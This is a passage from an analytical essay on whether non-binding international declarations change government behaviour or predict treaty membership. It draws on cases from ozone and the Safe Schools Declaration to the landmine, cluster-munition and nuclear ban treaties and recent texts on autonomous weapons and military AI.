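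Policy did change on the other three issues. Governments required oil tankers to install equipment that reduced discharges at sea, but the negotiators hardly mentioned the goal of eliminating pollution. The United States had also threatened to require the equipment on every tanker entering its ports. On acid rain, Britain's government was the only one the goal might have influenced. Margaret Thatcher resisted emission cuts for years before accepting in 1988 that the threat was real. By then British parties were competing for environmental votes, North Sea gas was replacing coal and the scientific evidence was much stronger, so the goal played a marginal role at most.

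The ozone layer is the most promising case. In 1985 governments adopted a convention with the broad goal of protecting the layer, and two years later they agreed binding cuts in the chemicals that damage it. Benveniste and colleagues think the goal may have helped campaigners press reluctant governments and encouraged supportive ones to go further. Britain went from lagging behind other countries to leading them in 1988, after a scientific panel reported unexpectedly large ozone losses and campaigners called for a boycott of aerosols. Here too the new science could explain much of the change.

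This is evidence against the idea that a lofty goal changes the conduct of unwilling governments. It is weaker evidence about declarations in general, because the goals studied were clauses inside treaties. Several were also vague, despite the researchers' definition. The desertification goal, for example, is to "combat desertification". The method also leaves out agreements that paired a goal with binding targets, and governments may have cared most about those. A precise promise with a date might do better than the goals studied.

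### The Safe Schools Declaration

The Safe Schools Declaration gives a more direct test, because it is a separate non-binding text about conduct that outsiders can observe. Governments opened it for endorsement at a conference in Oslo in May 2015. It mainly concerns the military use of schools and universities in wartime. Soldiers and rebels turn them into barracks, weapons stores, firing positions and prisons, which deprives pupils of classrooms and can make the buildings lawful targets.

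Endorsers promise to use guidelines against this practice and to bring them into their domestic policy and military procedures "as far as possible and appropriate". They also promise to collect data on attacks and military use, investigate alleged violations of the law, assist victims and try to keep education going during conflict. The text sets no deadline for changing a law or a military manual.

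The Global Coalition to Protect Education from Attack (GCPEA), a group of UN agencies and non-governmental organisations, has published the main evidence that the Declaration works. GCPEA's *Practical Impact of the Safe Schools Declaration* (2022) covers 13 countries that endorsed the Declaration in 2015 or 2016 and had at least one reported case of military use between 2015 and 2020. Reported cases fell from at least 180 in 2015 to some 70 in 2020, a drop of about 61%.

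The total combines very different national trends. Reports decreased in Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Somalia and South Sudan, stayed about the same in Nigeria and Palestine, and increased in Iraq and Sudan. Kenya, Lebanon, Mozambique and Niger had too few reports to show a trend. Some countries with an overall decrease had sharp increases during the period. In Afghanistan, UN-verified cases cited by GCPEA fell from 42 in 2016 to 17 in 2017 and 5 in 2018.

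Human Rights Watch's *Global Surge in Attacks on Education Continues Rising More Than 40 Percent* (2026) notes that GCPEA urges every state to endorse the Declaration, so the coalition has an interest in the result. Its figures shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, particularly as it published the increases along with the decreases, but an independent count would be more persuasive.

*Education under Attack 2026* (Bachta and Pearce, 2026) recorded about 1,912 reports of military use in 2024 and 2025, compared with around 1,000 in the previous two years. By February 2026, 123 states had endorsed the Declaration, ten more than at the end of 2021. The new total is not comparable with the earlier figures of 180 and 70, because it covers two years instead of one and includes 28 countries in armed conflict, whether or not they had endorsed the Declaration. It therefore does not show that the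 Declaration had stopped working.

### Why the counts cannot settle it

The counts depend on how closely people monitor attacks. Bachta and Pearce, who collected reports from the UN, aid and human rights organisations, the media and a database of political violence, attribute some of the recent increases in attacks on education to better reporting. Insecurity Insight's *Education in Danger Monthly News Brief* (2026) recorded an average of 32 attacks on education a month between 2017 and 2022 and 168 a month in 2025, and attributes the rise to both better monitoring and more violence. Endorsement might even raise the count, because endorsers promise to collect data.

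GCPEA also counts military use by rebels and other armed groups, although only states endorse the Declaration. If a rebel army loses a war and leaves the schools it occupied, the total falls even if the government's conduct has not changed. The number of incidents is also a poor measure of how long pupils lost their schools, since an occupation may last one night or several years.

Another problem is that the comparison starts in 2015, the year 12 of the 13 countries endorsed, so the figures cannot show whether military use was already falling. In the IMF data, restrictions fell steeply in the four years before acceptance, and a comparison starting in the year of acceptance would have missed that fall.

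A sound test would follow endorsers and comparable non-endorsers from several years before endorsement to several years after. It would need similar reporting in both groups and separate figures for state forces, and it would have to adjust for the intensity of fighting. Suppose that military use in comparable non-endorsing countries fell from 100 cases to 45 over the same five years (an invented figure). If the endorsers had followed the same trend, their 180 cases would have fallen to 81. The actual figure was 70, so only 11 of the 110 fewer cases could be credited to the Declaration. If cases had not fallen among the non-endorsers, the evidence for a large effect would be much stronger.

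Researchers could also compare government troops with armed groups in the same country. If both left schools at the same rate, a lull in the fighting would be the more likely explanation. This comparison has its own weakness, because a government that drives rebels out of a town may take over the school they were using.

Until someone carries out such a test, the best evidence comes from tracing individual decisions. Denmark shows how easily a policy can be credited to the wrong cause. GCPEA lists Denmark among the countries that updated their military manuals to protect schools, but Denmark published its manual in September 2016 and endorsed the Declaration in May 2017. A 2019 English translation added footnotes citing the Declaration. The order of events suggests that Denmark endorsed a policy it already had, though the campaign for the Declaration might have influenced the manual's drafters.

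The Central African Republic provides better evidence of influence than a fall in a country's total does, because the wording of a directive issued there can be traced to the guidelines. After the country endorsed the declaration, the UN peacekeeping mission there issued the directive, which copied much of the guidelines and barred parties to the conflict from using schools. In 2016 the mission got armed groups to leave five schools, and in 2020 the government made the occupation of schools a crime.

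However, an order does not guarantee that military use of schools will fall. Sudan told all its army divisions in 2017 not to use schools, and the UN verified that state forces left at least three schools in 2018. But Sudan was one of the two countries where GCPEA found an overall increase in reported military use by 2020. Other armed groups may account for some of that increase, which is another reason to count state forces separately.

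### When a promise might hold without law

Simmons gives three reasons why accepting the IMF's Article VIII makes it harder for a country to reverse its policy. The rule sets a clear standard, the IMF's regular consultations reveal whether the country is meeting it, and outsiders have grounds to object if it is not. A non-binding declaration could provide all three, but most provide few of them.

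For signing to change behaviour, other people have to be able to see a breach. Oil tankers are a useful comparison, although their rules were binding. According to Benveniste and colleagues, shipowners complied almost fully with an expensive requirement to install separate ballast tanks, but ships continued to discharge more oil than the limits allowed. Inspectors can check tanks in port, whereas a discharge at sea may go unseen. The United States also encouraged compliance by threatening to close its ports to tankers without the equipment, so visibility was not the only difference. Outside monitors can help when the public cannot easily check a promise, as researchers do when they score AI companies on their safety pledges.

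Visibility achieves little unless someone who sees the breach can punish the government for it. Simmons found that democracies were no better than other countries at complying with Article VIII after controlling for the rule of law, although many theories expect voters to do the punishing. Moving from a low to a high score on a six-point rule-of-law scale reduced the predicted chance of a breach by 45 percentage points. Simmons attributes this to investors, who expect countries with a strong rule of law to keep their word, which gives those governments more to lose. Benveniste and colleagues add that researchers have struggled to show that fear of a domestic backlash holds leaders to their promises. A domestic audience is therefore more likely to matter if it already cares about the subject and has some leverage, as British environmental voters did in the late 1980s.

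Reciprocity can replace a domestic audience when each side's restraint benefits the other. The United States and the Soviet Union followed the SALT II limits on this basis, and the 2015 agreement between the United States and China on commercial cyber theft rested on mutual restraint. The evidence from Article VIII is less direct. A country whose neighbours often broke the rule was 62 points more likely to break it than one whose neighbours rarely did. Simmons attributes this to competition for investors, who are less likely to punish a breach when everyone nearby is committing it, rather than to retaliation. For the Safe Schools Declaration, reciprocity is probably weak. A government whose soldiers occupy its own country's schools does not directly harm most other endorsers, and they have no obvious way to respond in kind.

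A precise promise with a date makes all these pressures easier to apply, because it fixes the point at which a government has failed. In 2018 a working group in Nigeria proposed a law to stop the armed forces from requisitioning schools, and by January 2022 it had not passed. Since the Declaration has no deadline, nobody could say that Nigeria had broken its promise. The sulphur agreement gave a percentage, a base year and a final date, so anyone with emissions data could check whether a country had met it. But precision also increases screening. Britain had signed the earlier convention, with its loose promise to reduce air pollution "as far as possible", but refused to sign the 30% target.

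## How groups of willing states turn declarations into treaties

When any one state can veto a treaty, the governments that want it can negotiate among themselves elsewhere. Groups of governments did this over landmines in the 1990s and reused the method for cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Each group started with a non-binding declaration, which helped it find out who was willing to go on to a treaty.

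The method has four steps. A few governments draft a declaration that states a treaty as its goal, preferably with a deadline. They or the UN General Assembly then call a conference under rules that allow a vote. The states that attend adopt a text, over objections if necessary. States then sign and ratify the treaty, which takes effect once a fixed number have ratified it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have proposed using this method to move the subject out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

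### Landmines and cluster munitions

In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened its rules on landmines without banning them. That October, Canada hosted governments that favoured a ban, and 50 states endorsed the Ottawa Declaration, which called for a binding ban as soon as possible. The declaration set no deadline, but in his closing speech Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited the delegates to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated.

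In June 1997, 97 states endorsed a further declaration in Brussels, which committed them to negotiate a full ban and sign it in December. The organisers expected governments to endorse it if they wanted full rights at the talks. The talks opened in Oslo in September, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for several exceptions, including one for mines in Korea and a nine-year delay on some obligations. Under a consensus rule, it could have held up the text until it got them, but it found too little support and gave up. The other states adopted the Mine Ban Treaty a day later, and 122 states signed it in December.

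Norway led the effort on cluster munitions after CCW members failed to agree in November 2006 to negotiate a ban. In February 2007 it hosted 49 states in Oslo, and all except Japan, Poland and Romania endorsed the Oslo Declaration. In the declaration itself, the 46 endorsers promised to conclude a treaty by 2008. They met that deadline in May 2008, when 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin, and 94 signed it that December.

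The Dublin negotiators made concessions to win over American allies. The treaty lets members fight alongside states that still use cluster munitions, and its definition exempts some advanced weapons with fewer than ten submunitions (the small bombs they scatter). Britain, which had hoped to keep part of its stock, accepted the ban in the last days of the talks. Hesitant states can therefore bargain without a veto, but only for terms that the others will accept.

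### From the Humanitarian Pledge to the nuclear ban

The Humanitarian Pledge began as a promise by one government, Austria. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, and attendance rose from 127 states to 158. At the end of the last conference, in Vienna, Austria spoke "solely in her national capacity" and promised to help "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons", according to *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Other governments then adopted the promise.

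Support grew quickly. At the Vienna conference, 44 states called for a ban, according to Article 36's *Austria pledges to work for ban on nuclear weapons* (2014). *Humanitarian Pledge*, a copy of the text published by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, lists the Pledge's 108 endorsers as of 1 June 2015. The total eventually reached 127, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). The Pledge was looser than the Oslo Declaration because it had no deadline and did not explicitly call for a new treaty.

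Its supporters took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* reports that in October 2015 an Assembly committee voted 135 to 12, with 33 abstentions, to set up a working group on disarmament talks. A year later the same committee voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to negotiate a ban. Support fell by only 12 votes, but opposition more than tripled and abstentions fell by about half. This suggests that states are more likely to take a side when a proposal has consequences.

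The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies boycotted the negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands attended because its parliament insisted, and cast the only vote against the treaty in July 2017. Singapore abstained and 122 states voted in favour. Because so many opponents were absent, the 122 to 1 vote overstates how widely states agreed.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
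|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | October 1996 | February 2007 | December 2014 |
| Endorsers | 50 | 46 | 127 |
| Treaty adopted | September 1997 | May 2008 | July 2017 |
| Time from declaration to adoption | 11 months | 15 months | 2 years 7 months |
| Signatures when the treaty opened | 122 | 94 | 50 |
| Ratifications needed | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Treaty in force | March 1999 | August 2010 | January 2021 |
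| Time from declaration to entry into force | 2 years 5 months | 3 years 5 months | 6 years 1 month |

The two campaigns with a deadline were much faster than the one on nuclear weapons, but nuclear weapons are also a harder subject, so these three cases cannot show how much the deadlines contributed. The totals are also not conversion rates, because they do not track the same states from declaration to treaty. Most of the 122 governments that signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997 had not endorsed the Ottawa Declaration, and the United States endorsed the declaration but never joined the treaty.

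### Did the Pledge predict who would sign?

For the nuclear ban, individual states can be followed. The treaty had 95 signatories and 74 parties in September 2025, according to *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (Shetty, 2025). Tonga acceded in July 2026, according to the United Nations depositary notice *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), and Gabon signed in September, according to Newsroom America. That makes 96 signatories and 75 parties. Five of the parties acceded without signing, so 101 states have signed or joined. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) gives the same total, counting 75 parties and 26 states that have signed but not joined.

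Twenty-six states have signed without ratifying, more than the 21 that Andersson Sundén and colleagues reported. Subtracting the 74 parties of September 2025 from the 95 signatories gives 21, but four of those parties had acceded without signing, so the correct figure for that date was 25.

The table below compares the June 2015 list of endorsers with the status list in the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, updated to November 2026. It covers the 197 states that can join international treaties.

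| | Signed or joined | Did neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by June 2015 | 74 | 34 | 108 |
| Had not endorsed | 27 | 62 | 89 |
| Total | 101 | 96 | 197 |

Of the endorsers, 69% went on to sign or join, compared with 30% of other states. Endorsers make up 73% of the states that signed or joined and 35% of those that did neither, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.1. Counting only states that became parties, the rates are 55% for endorsers (59 of 108) and 18% for other states (16 of 89), and the ratio is 2.0. Endorsement alone was therefore useful evidence that a state would go on to binding cooperation, though much weaker evidence than endorsement of the demanding declaration in the earlier example, which had a ratio of 7.

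Nineteen more states endorsed the Pledge after June 2015, and the result depends on how many of them later signed the treaty. The ratio would be 2.6 if all 19 signed and 1.3 if none did.

Most observers would also have known whether a state had nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's. Mathy (2023), in *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?*, counts 44 such states: nine with their own weapons and 35 under a "nuclear umbrella", which means a nuclear-armed ally has promised to defend them. Of the 44, only Tajikistan, an ally of Russia, and Macedonia, which was not yet in NATO, had endorsed the Pledge by June 2015. Only Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan have signed or joined the treaty.

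Without these 44 states, the Pledge loses most of its predictive value. Among the remaining 153, 74 of the 99 that signed or joined had endorsed it (75%), but so had 32 of the 54 that did neither (59%). The ratio of the two rates falls to 1.3, and it could be between 0.8 and 1.6 depending on the 19 later endorsers. The Pledge mostly separated states that depend on nuclear weapons from states that don't, and a list of alliances would have done the same.

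Of the 34 endorsers that have neither signed nor joined the treaty, a dozen are members of the Arab League, including Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Iran, Argentina, Serbia and Singapore are also among the 34. The Pledge called for endorsers to "pursue effective measures" against nuclear weapons but did not specify which measures, so they could endorse it and later object to the treaty.

In April 2015 Austria read a statement at a review meeting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It declared that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons again "under any circumstances" but asked for no new law, which made it easier to support. *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* lists the 159 states behind it. They include all 101 states that have since signed or joined the ban and 58 of the 96 that have not, so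 states that signed or joined were only 1.7 times as likely to have supported the statement. But none of the 38 states that stayed off the list has signed or joined. By Mathy's count, 33 of them were nuclear-armed or under a nuclear umbrella.

Two days later Australia read a more cautious statement for 26 states, mostly NATO members. The states agreed that nuclear war "must never occur", called for gradual steps and warned that there were "no short cuts". None of the 26 has signed the ban, not even Finland, Georgia, Iceland and Japan, which had joined both statements. When two rival texts are available, a state's choice of the milder one is better evidence of whether it will join a treaty than its support for the general aim.

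### Neighbours and security costs

Mathy also tested why some states commit to the ban, and in particular whether they follow their neighbours. Mathy divided most of the world into 14 regional groups and measured the pressure on a state by the share of the other members of its group that had signed or acceded to the treaty before it took effect in January 2021. For Jamaica, that was nine of the 12 other members of the Caribbean Community. Mathy counted committing as a loss of security for states that had nuclear weapons or were under a nuclear umbrella.

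Mathy mainly used qualitative comparative analysis, which involves sorting cases by their combination of conditions and looking for combinations that nearly always go with the outcome. Mathy found one that went with commitment, shared by 83 states that faced strong regional pressure, had no such security drawback and already belonged to a nuclear-weapon-free zone, whose members renounce nuclear weapons by regional treaty. By February 2023, 70 of these states had signed or joined the ban. The Bahamas, Solomon Islands and Tonga have since done so, raising the share from 84% to 88%.

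None of the 40 states that were nuclear-armed or under an ally's nuclear umbrella, and that belonged to no nuclear-weapon-free zone, had signed. A statistical model of ratification alone gave similar results. States were more likely to ratify if their neighbours had committed or if they had ratified a regional zone treaty, and less likely if they depended on nuclear weapons. Having a local organisation allied to ICAN made no significant difference. More than 400 of ICAN's 650 partner organisations were in the United States or allied countries, where governments had the strongest reasons to refuse.

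Mathy concludes that regional pressure works only when security costs are low. The evidence that it works in those cases is not conclusive, because neighbours often share a history and a foreign policy and may reach the same decision without influencing one another. The evidence that it fails when security costs are high is weaker, because very few states with a security cost faced strong regional pressure. China, Japan and South Korea did by Mathy's measure, but only because the study grouped them with Southeast Asia. Most NATO members are surrounded by other NATO members, so there is little evidence of what one of them would do if its neighbours joined.

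Singapore's case suggests that security matters even where the study recorded no drawback to joining. Singapore endorsed the Pledge and took part in the negotiations, but was the only participant to abstain on the final text. The rest of Southeast Asia's regional bloc voted for it and later signed. Singapore had wanted the treaty to let each state decide whether nuclear weapons could pass through its territory, but the other negotiators refused. Under a 2005 agreement the United States can use naval bases in Singapore, and American submarines carry nuclear weapons. Argentina's position is harder to explain. It endorsed the Pledge and voted for the treaty, then spent years "analyzing the impact". ICAN's then director blamed pressure from the United States.

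Two states with a security guarantee from Russia are exceptions. Kazakhstan ratified the ban in 2019, and Kyrgyzstan signed it in September 2025. Both also belong to Central Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone. A nuclear umbrella therefore does not always prevent a state from signing the ban, at least if the state has already renounced nuclear weapons by treaty.

States that would give up little by joining a treaty are more often held back by delay than by opposition. At the end of 2023, 47 of the 104 members of the five regional nuclear-weapon-free zones had not become parties to the nuclear weapons ban, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to promote universal adherence to the Treaty*. Of these, 21 had signed, 20 others supported the treaty and only six were undecided. Even Brazil, one of the six governments that ICAN credits with leading the campaign for negotiations,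 has signed but not ratified.

### When the great powers lead

A declaration can also become a treaty within a consensus forum if the great powers want it to. In December 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles on outer space. Its main principles were that no state may claim territory there and that each state is responsible for what it launches. The United States and the Soviet Union had first settled the wording between themselves. In October the Assembly had also called on all states not to place nuclear weapons in orbit.

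The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a treaty in 1966, and the UN committee on outer space, which works by consensus, combined their drafts. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and took effect that October, less than four years after the 1963 declaration. It repeated many of the declaration's principles and added a binding ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

This route differs from the others in its rule for entry into force. The states that wanted to ban nuclear weapons let any 50 states bring their treaty into force, so that no state could block it by staying out. The Outer Space Treaty needed only five ratifications, but they had to include those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, so the space powers knew that it could not take effect without them.

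Every UN member supported the 1963 declaration, so the list of supporters did not help predict who would join the treaty. The private agreement between the two governments able to put weapons in space was the useful evidence. When a declaration is unanimous, it therefore helps to know who negotiated the text and whether they still agree.

### What the members gave up

Critics object that treaties among the willing bind only states that had little to give up. This is largely true of the nuclear ban. All of its parties belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most also belong to regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, so they had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states or the countries under American nuclear protection had joined when the ban treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026 (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed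 Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026).

The ban gives its members new duties to help people harmed by nuclear weapons and clean up contaminated land. At the review conference, they agreed to set up an international mechanism to assist victims. They also adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, which is much easier to reach when opponents have declined to join. Even so, they put off creating a trust fund for victim assistance, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

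The objection is weaker for conventional weapons. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions have destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions. Some of these weapons were old and would have been scrapped anyway, but some states gave up weapons they had expected to need. Britain and Germany gave up large stocks of cluster munitions, and Finland destroyed about a million mines that its army had planned to use along its long land border. The United States, Russia and China, which have some of the largest arsenals, joined neither treaty and so gave up nothing under them.

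Great-power treaties are open to the same objection. In 1967 a missile on the ground was cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Soviet Union also kept testing a system that would send a warhead along an orbital path and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. American officials decided this did not violate the Outer Space Treaty. Both powers had renounced something they hardly wanted, but they were at least the states capable of breaking the promise.

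Supporters of treaties among willing states reply that a ban also influences states that never join, by making the weapon less acceptable. American policy on landmines offers some evidence. In 2014 the United States, still outside the Mine Ban Treaty, announced that it would stop using anti-personnel mines except in Korea. The first Trump administration reversed this policy in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In November 2024, however, the Biden administration approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. It had been supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions since July 2023. Russia has used both weapons extensively in the war. Any influence the treaties had on American policy was too weak to outweigh an ally's needs in a major war.

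Nuclear-armed states show even less sign of being influenced by the ban. They still have more than 12,000 warheads, and allAfrica reports that the total is likely to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. Supporters of the ban expected it to encourage disarmament, though it cannot be blamed for the treaty's expiry.

Any effect is more likely to appear among allies of the nuclear powers. Mathy notes that many umbrella states find it politically uncomfortable to reject the ban outright. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first two meetings of its parties, in 2022 and 2023, but not to the 2025 meeting. In September 2026 a vote on the treaty was pending in Spain, another NATO member, according to Newsroom America. An ally can send an observer or hold a vote without giving up nuclear protection, so neither is strong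 evidence that it will join. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) classes 71% of all states as supportive, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

### How long binding cooperation lasts

No party left the Mine Ban Treaty in the first 26 years after it took effect. Then Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, in March 2025. All five governments gave the threat from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their main reason.

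The five departing states made up about 3% of the treaty's 166 parties in mid-2025. That share is small, but the departures are worrying because all five states border Russia and are among the members most likely to need mines. A treaty can keep nearly all its members for decades if hardly any are seriously tempted to leave, so a better test is how many stay when the banned weapon becomes valuable to them again. Norway, which also borders Russia, announced in 2025 that it would remain, so a greater security risk does not always lead a member to leave.

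The five had also joined late. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia became parties between 2003 and 2005. Poland signed in 1997 but did not ratify until 2012, the same year that Finland, which had long regarded mines as essential to its defence, acceded. The delays suggested that joining meant giving up a lot, particularly for Finland and Poland. Most late joiners have stayed, so slow ratification alone does not predict withdrawal, but it is a reason to ask what a state is giving up and how that might change.

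Joining the treaty still constrained the five governments in ways a declaration could not have. To leave, they needed votes in parliament and had to give six months' notice, during which other states and campaigners could object. They also had to rebuild the mine stocks they had destroyed. Endorsers of a declaration can abandon it without telling anyone, and observers may learn of this only when soldiers start laying mines.

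A state that withdraws from the Mine Ban Treaty must give six months' notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine, which ratified the treaty in 2005, therefore could not leave during its war with Russia, when it most wanted to use mines. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations instead, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

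## Autonomous weapons: wide endorsement and no treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW, the UN convention on conventional weapons, for about 13 years. In that time they have endorsed several non-binding texts on these weapons and on military AI, and more than 150 states have voted year after year for UN resolutions that express concern. Governments have not begun to negotiate a treaty. A few powerful states want to avoid binding limits, and the CCW gives each of them a veto.

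### Texts without legal force

In November 2019 the CCW's parties adopted 11 guiding principles by consensus. They agreed that international humanitarian law, which regulates conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Russia, China and the United States all accepted the principles, so acceptance did not indicate whether a state would join a treaty or oppose one. Supporters of a treaty could treat the principles as a starting point, while opponents could cite them as proof that existing law was enough.

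In February 2023 the United States wrote its own text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which lists ten measures that armed forces "should" take. They include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials of the most consequential systems, rigorous testing, enough training that operators don't trust a machine's recommendations too readily, and a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration covers every military use of AI, from payroll software to weapons, but it bans none of them and does not mention a treaty.

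The declaration demanded little of the United States, its author, which was largely asking other governments to adopt its existing rules. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, trace the measure on unintended bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles and note that NATO has a very similar one. They also cite a directive that the Pentagon already had as an example of senior oversight. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration, so this is an insider's account.

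Outsiders would also struggle to check whether an endorser keeps its word. The declaration says armed forces should make their development methods open to audit, but Steene and Jenks explain that this means audit by a state's own defence personnel. Endorsers promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and each government decides what is appropriate. The declaration therefore lacks a clear standard and a way for others to see a breach, two of the features that might lead states to keep a promise that isn't legally binding.

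Meanwhile, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain produced three more texts. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "Call to Action" at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

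| Text | Date | States behind it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles | November 2019 | All CCW parties | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | February 2023 | 32 by November 2023, more later | Author | No |
| Call to Action (The Hague) | February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action (Seoul) | September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña declaration | February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

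China did not endorse the last text, although its delegate told the summit that weapon systems must always remain under human control. Jin Liang, a *Beijing Daily* reporter whom Geopolitechs cites, writes that China found phrases such as "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would lock in the advantage of states that were already ahead. Jin says the United States refused because it wanted to keep that advantage. A Chinese state newspaper is a more reliable source on Beijing's reasoning than on Washington's, but Jin's further point applies to both countries. Neither can verify what the other does with military software, so each fears that a rival would endorse the rules and ignore them.

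The fall from about 60 endorsers to 35 is harder to explain. Some governments may have disliked the new text, and others may have seen little point in endorsing rules that the two leading military AI powers had refused.

### What 150 votes are worth

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In that first year, 164 states were in favour, 5 against and 8 abstained, according to *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

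The 2024 resolution passed by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and set up two days of consultations in New York open to all UN members. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, a few heavily armed states forced the sponsors to narrow the text. The 2025 resolution passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 96 states had attended the consultations, but that the new resolution arranged no more. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". In 2026 the number in favour rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

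The drop from 161 to 156 votes in favour reflects lower turnout rather than a loss of support. In 2024, 177 states voted, compared with 169 in 2025, and the number that opposed the resolution or abstained also fell, from 16 to 13. In December 2025, the full Assembly voted 164 to 6 for the same resolution, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

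None of these resolutions opened treaty negotiations, although the Assembly can do that by majority vote, as it did for nuclear weapons and cybercrime. The sponsors, led by Austria, instead wrote texts that supported the CCW's work. The veto in Geneva therefore only partly explains why there is no treaty. The states that wanted one had a majority in the Assembly but chose not to test whether it would hold for a stronger proposal.

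Support shrinks as the request becomes more specific. In November 2025, 156 states voted for the resolution. A year later, at a conference of the CCW's parties, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to Jurist. Only 42 had joined a statement in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW's working draft. This group included the Nordic countries (Creutz 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*). When some governments proposed a one-year deadline for the negotiations, about a dozen states backed it. These figures are not strictly comparable, since the CCW has 128 parties and the UN 193 members, and some sympathetic governments may not have got round to joining a statement. Still, the 156 votes are probably a very poor forecast of treaty membership.

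The same problem limits any comparison between the Political Declaration and the 2025 vote. By 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed the declaration. If all of them voted on the 2025 resolution, the totals confine each group to the following ranges:

| | Voted in favour | Opposed or abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by 1 November 2023 | 19 to 32 | 0 to 13 | 32 |
| Had not endorsed by then | 124 to 137 | 0 to 13 | 137 |
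| Total | 156 | 13 | 169 |

Between 59% and 100% of the early endorsers voted in favour, compared with 91% to 100% of the other voters. A majority of both groups therefore supported the resolution, but the table does not show which group supported it more, and the likelihood ratio could be above or below 1. Exact votes would narrow the ranges but would not make the comparison much more useful. Only 13 states opposed or abstained, so two or three governments could reverse the result, and the table does not list the votes of later endorsers separately. More importantly, the "Opposed or abstained" column does not include every opponent of a treaty. A government could vote for the resolution, which asked only for more work in a forum where it had a veto, and still intend to block a treaty there.

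### The American reversal

The United States shows how quickly an endorsement can lose its value as evidence. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration, recruited other governments to endorse it and voted for the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first 32 endorsers, and American officials planned regular meetings among them. In 2024 the United States voted for a broader resolution on AI in the military domain.

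A year later, under President Trump, the United States voted against a similar resolution. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the 2025 resolution passed by 166 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also opposed. It encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting in 2026, but created no legal duties. The American delegation objected that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Klare connects this to Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI.

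The United States also voted against a resolution on the use of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, which passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The resolution asked nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over their use, so the larger number of abstentions fits the pattern of support falling as requests become more specific.

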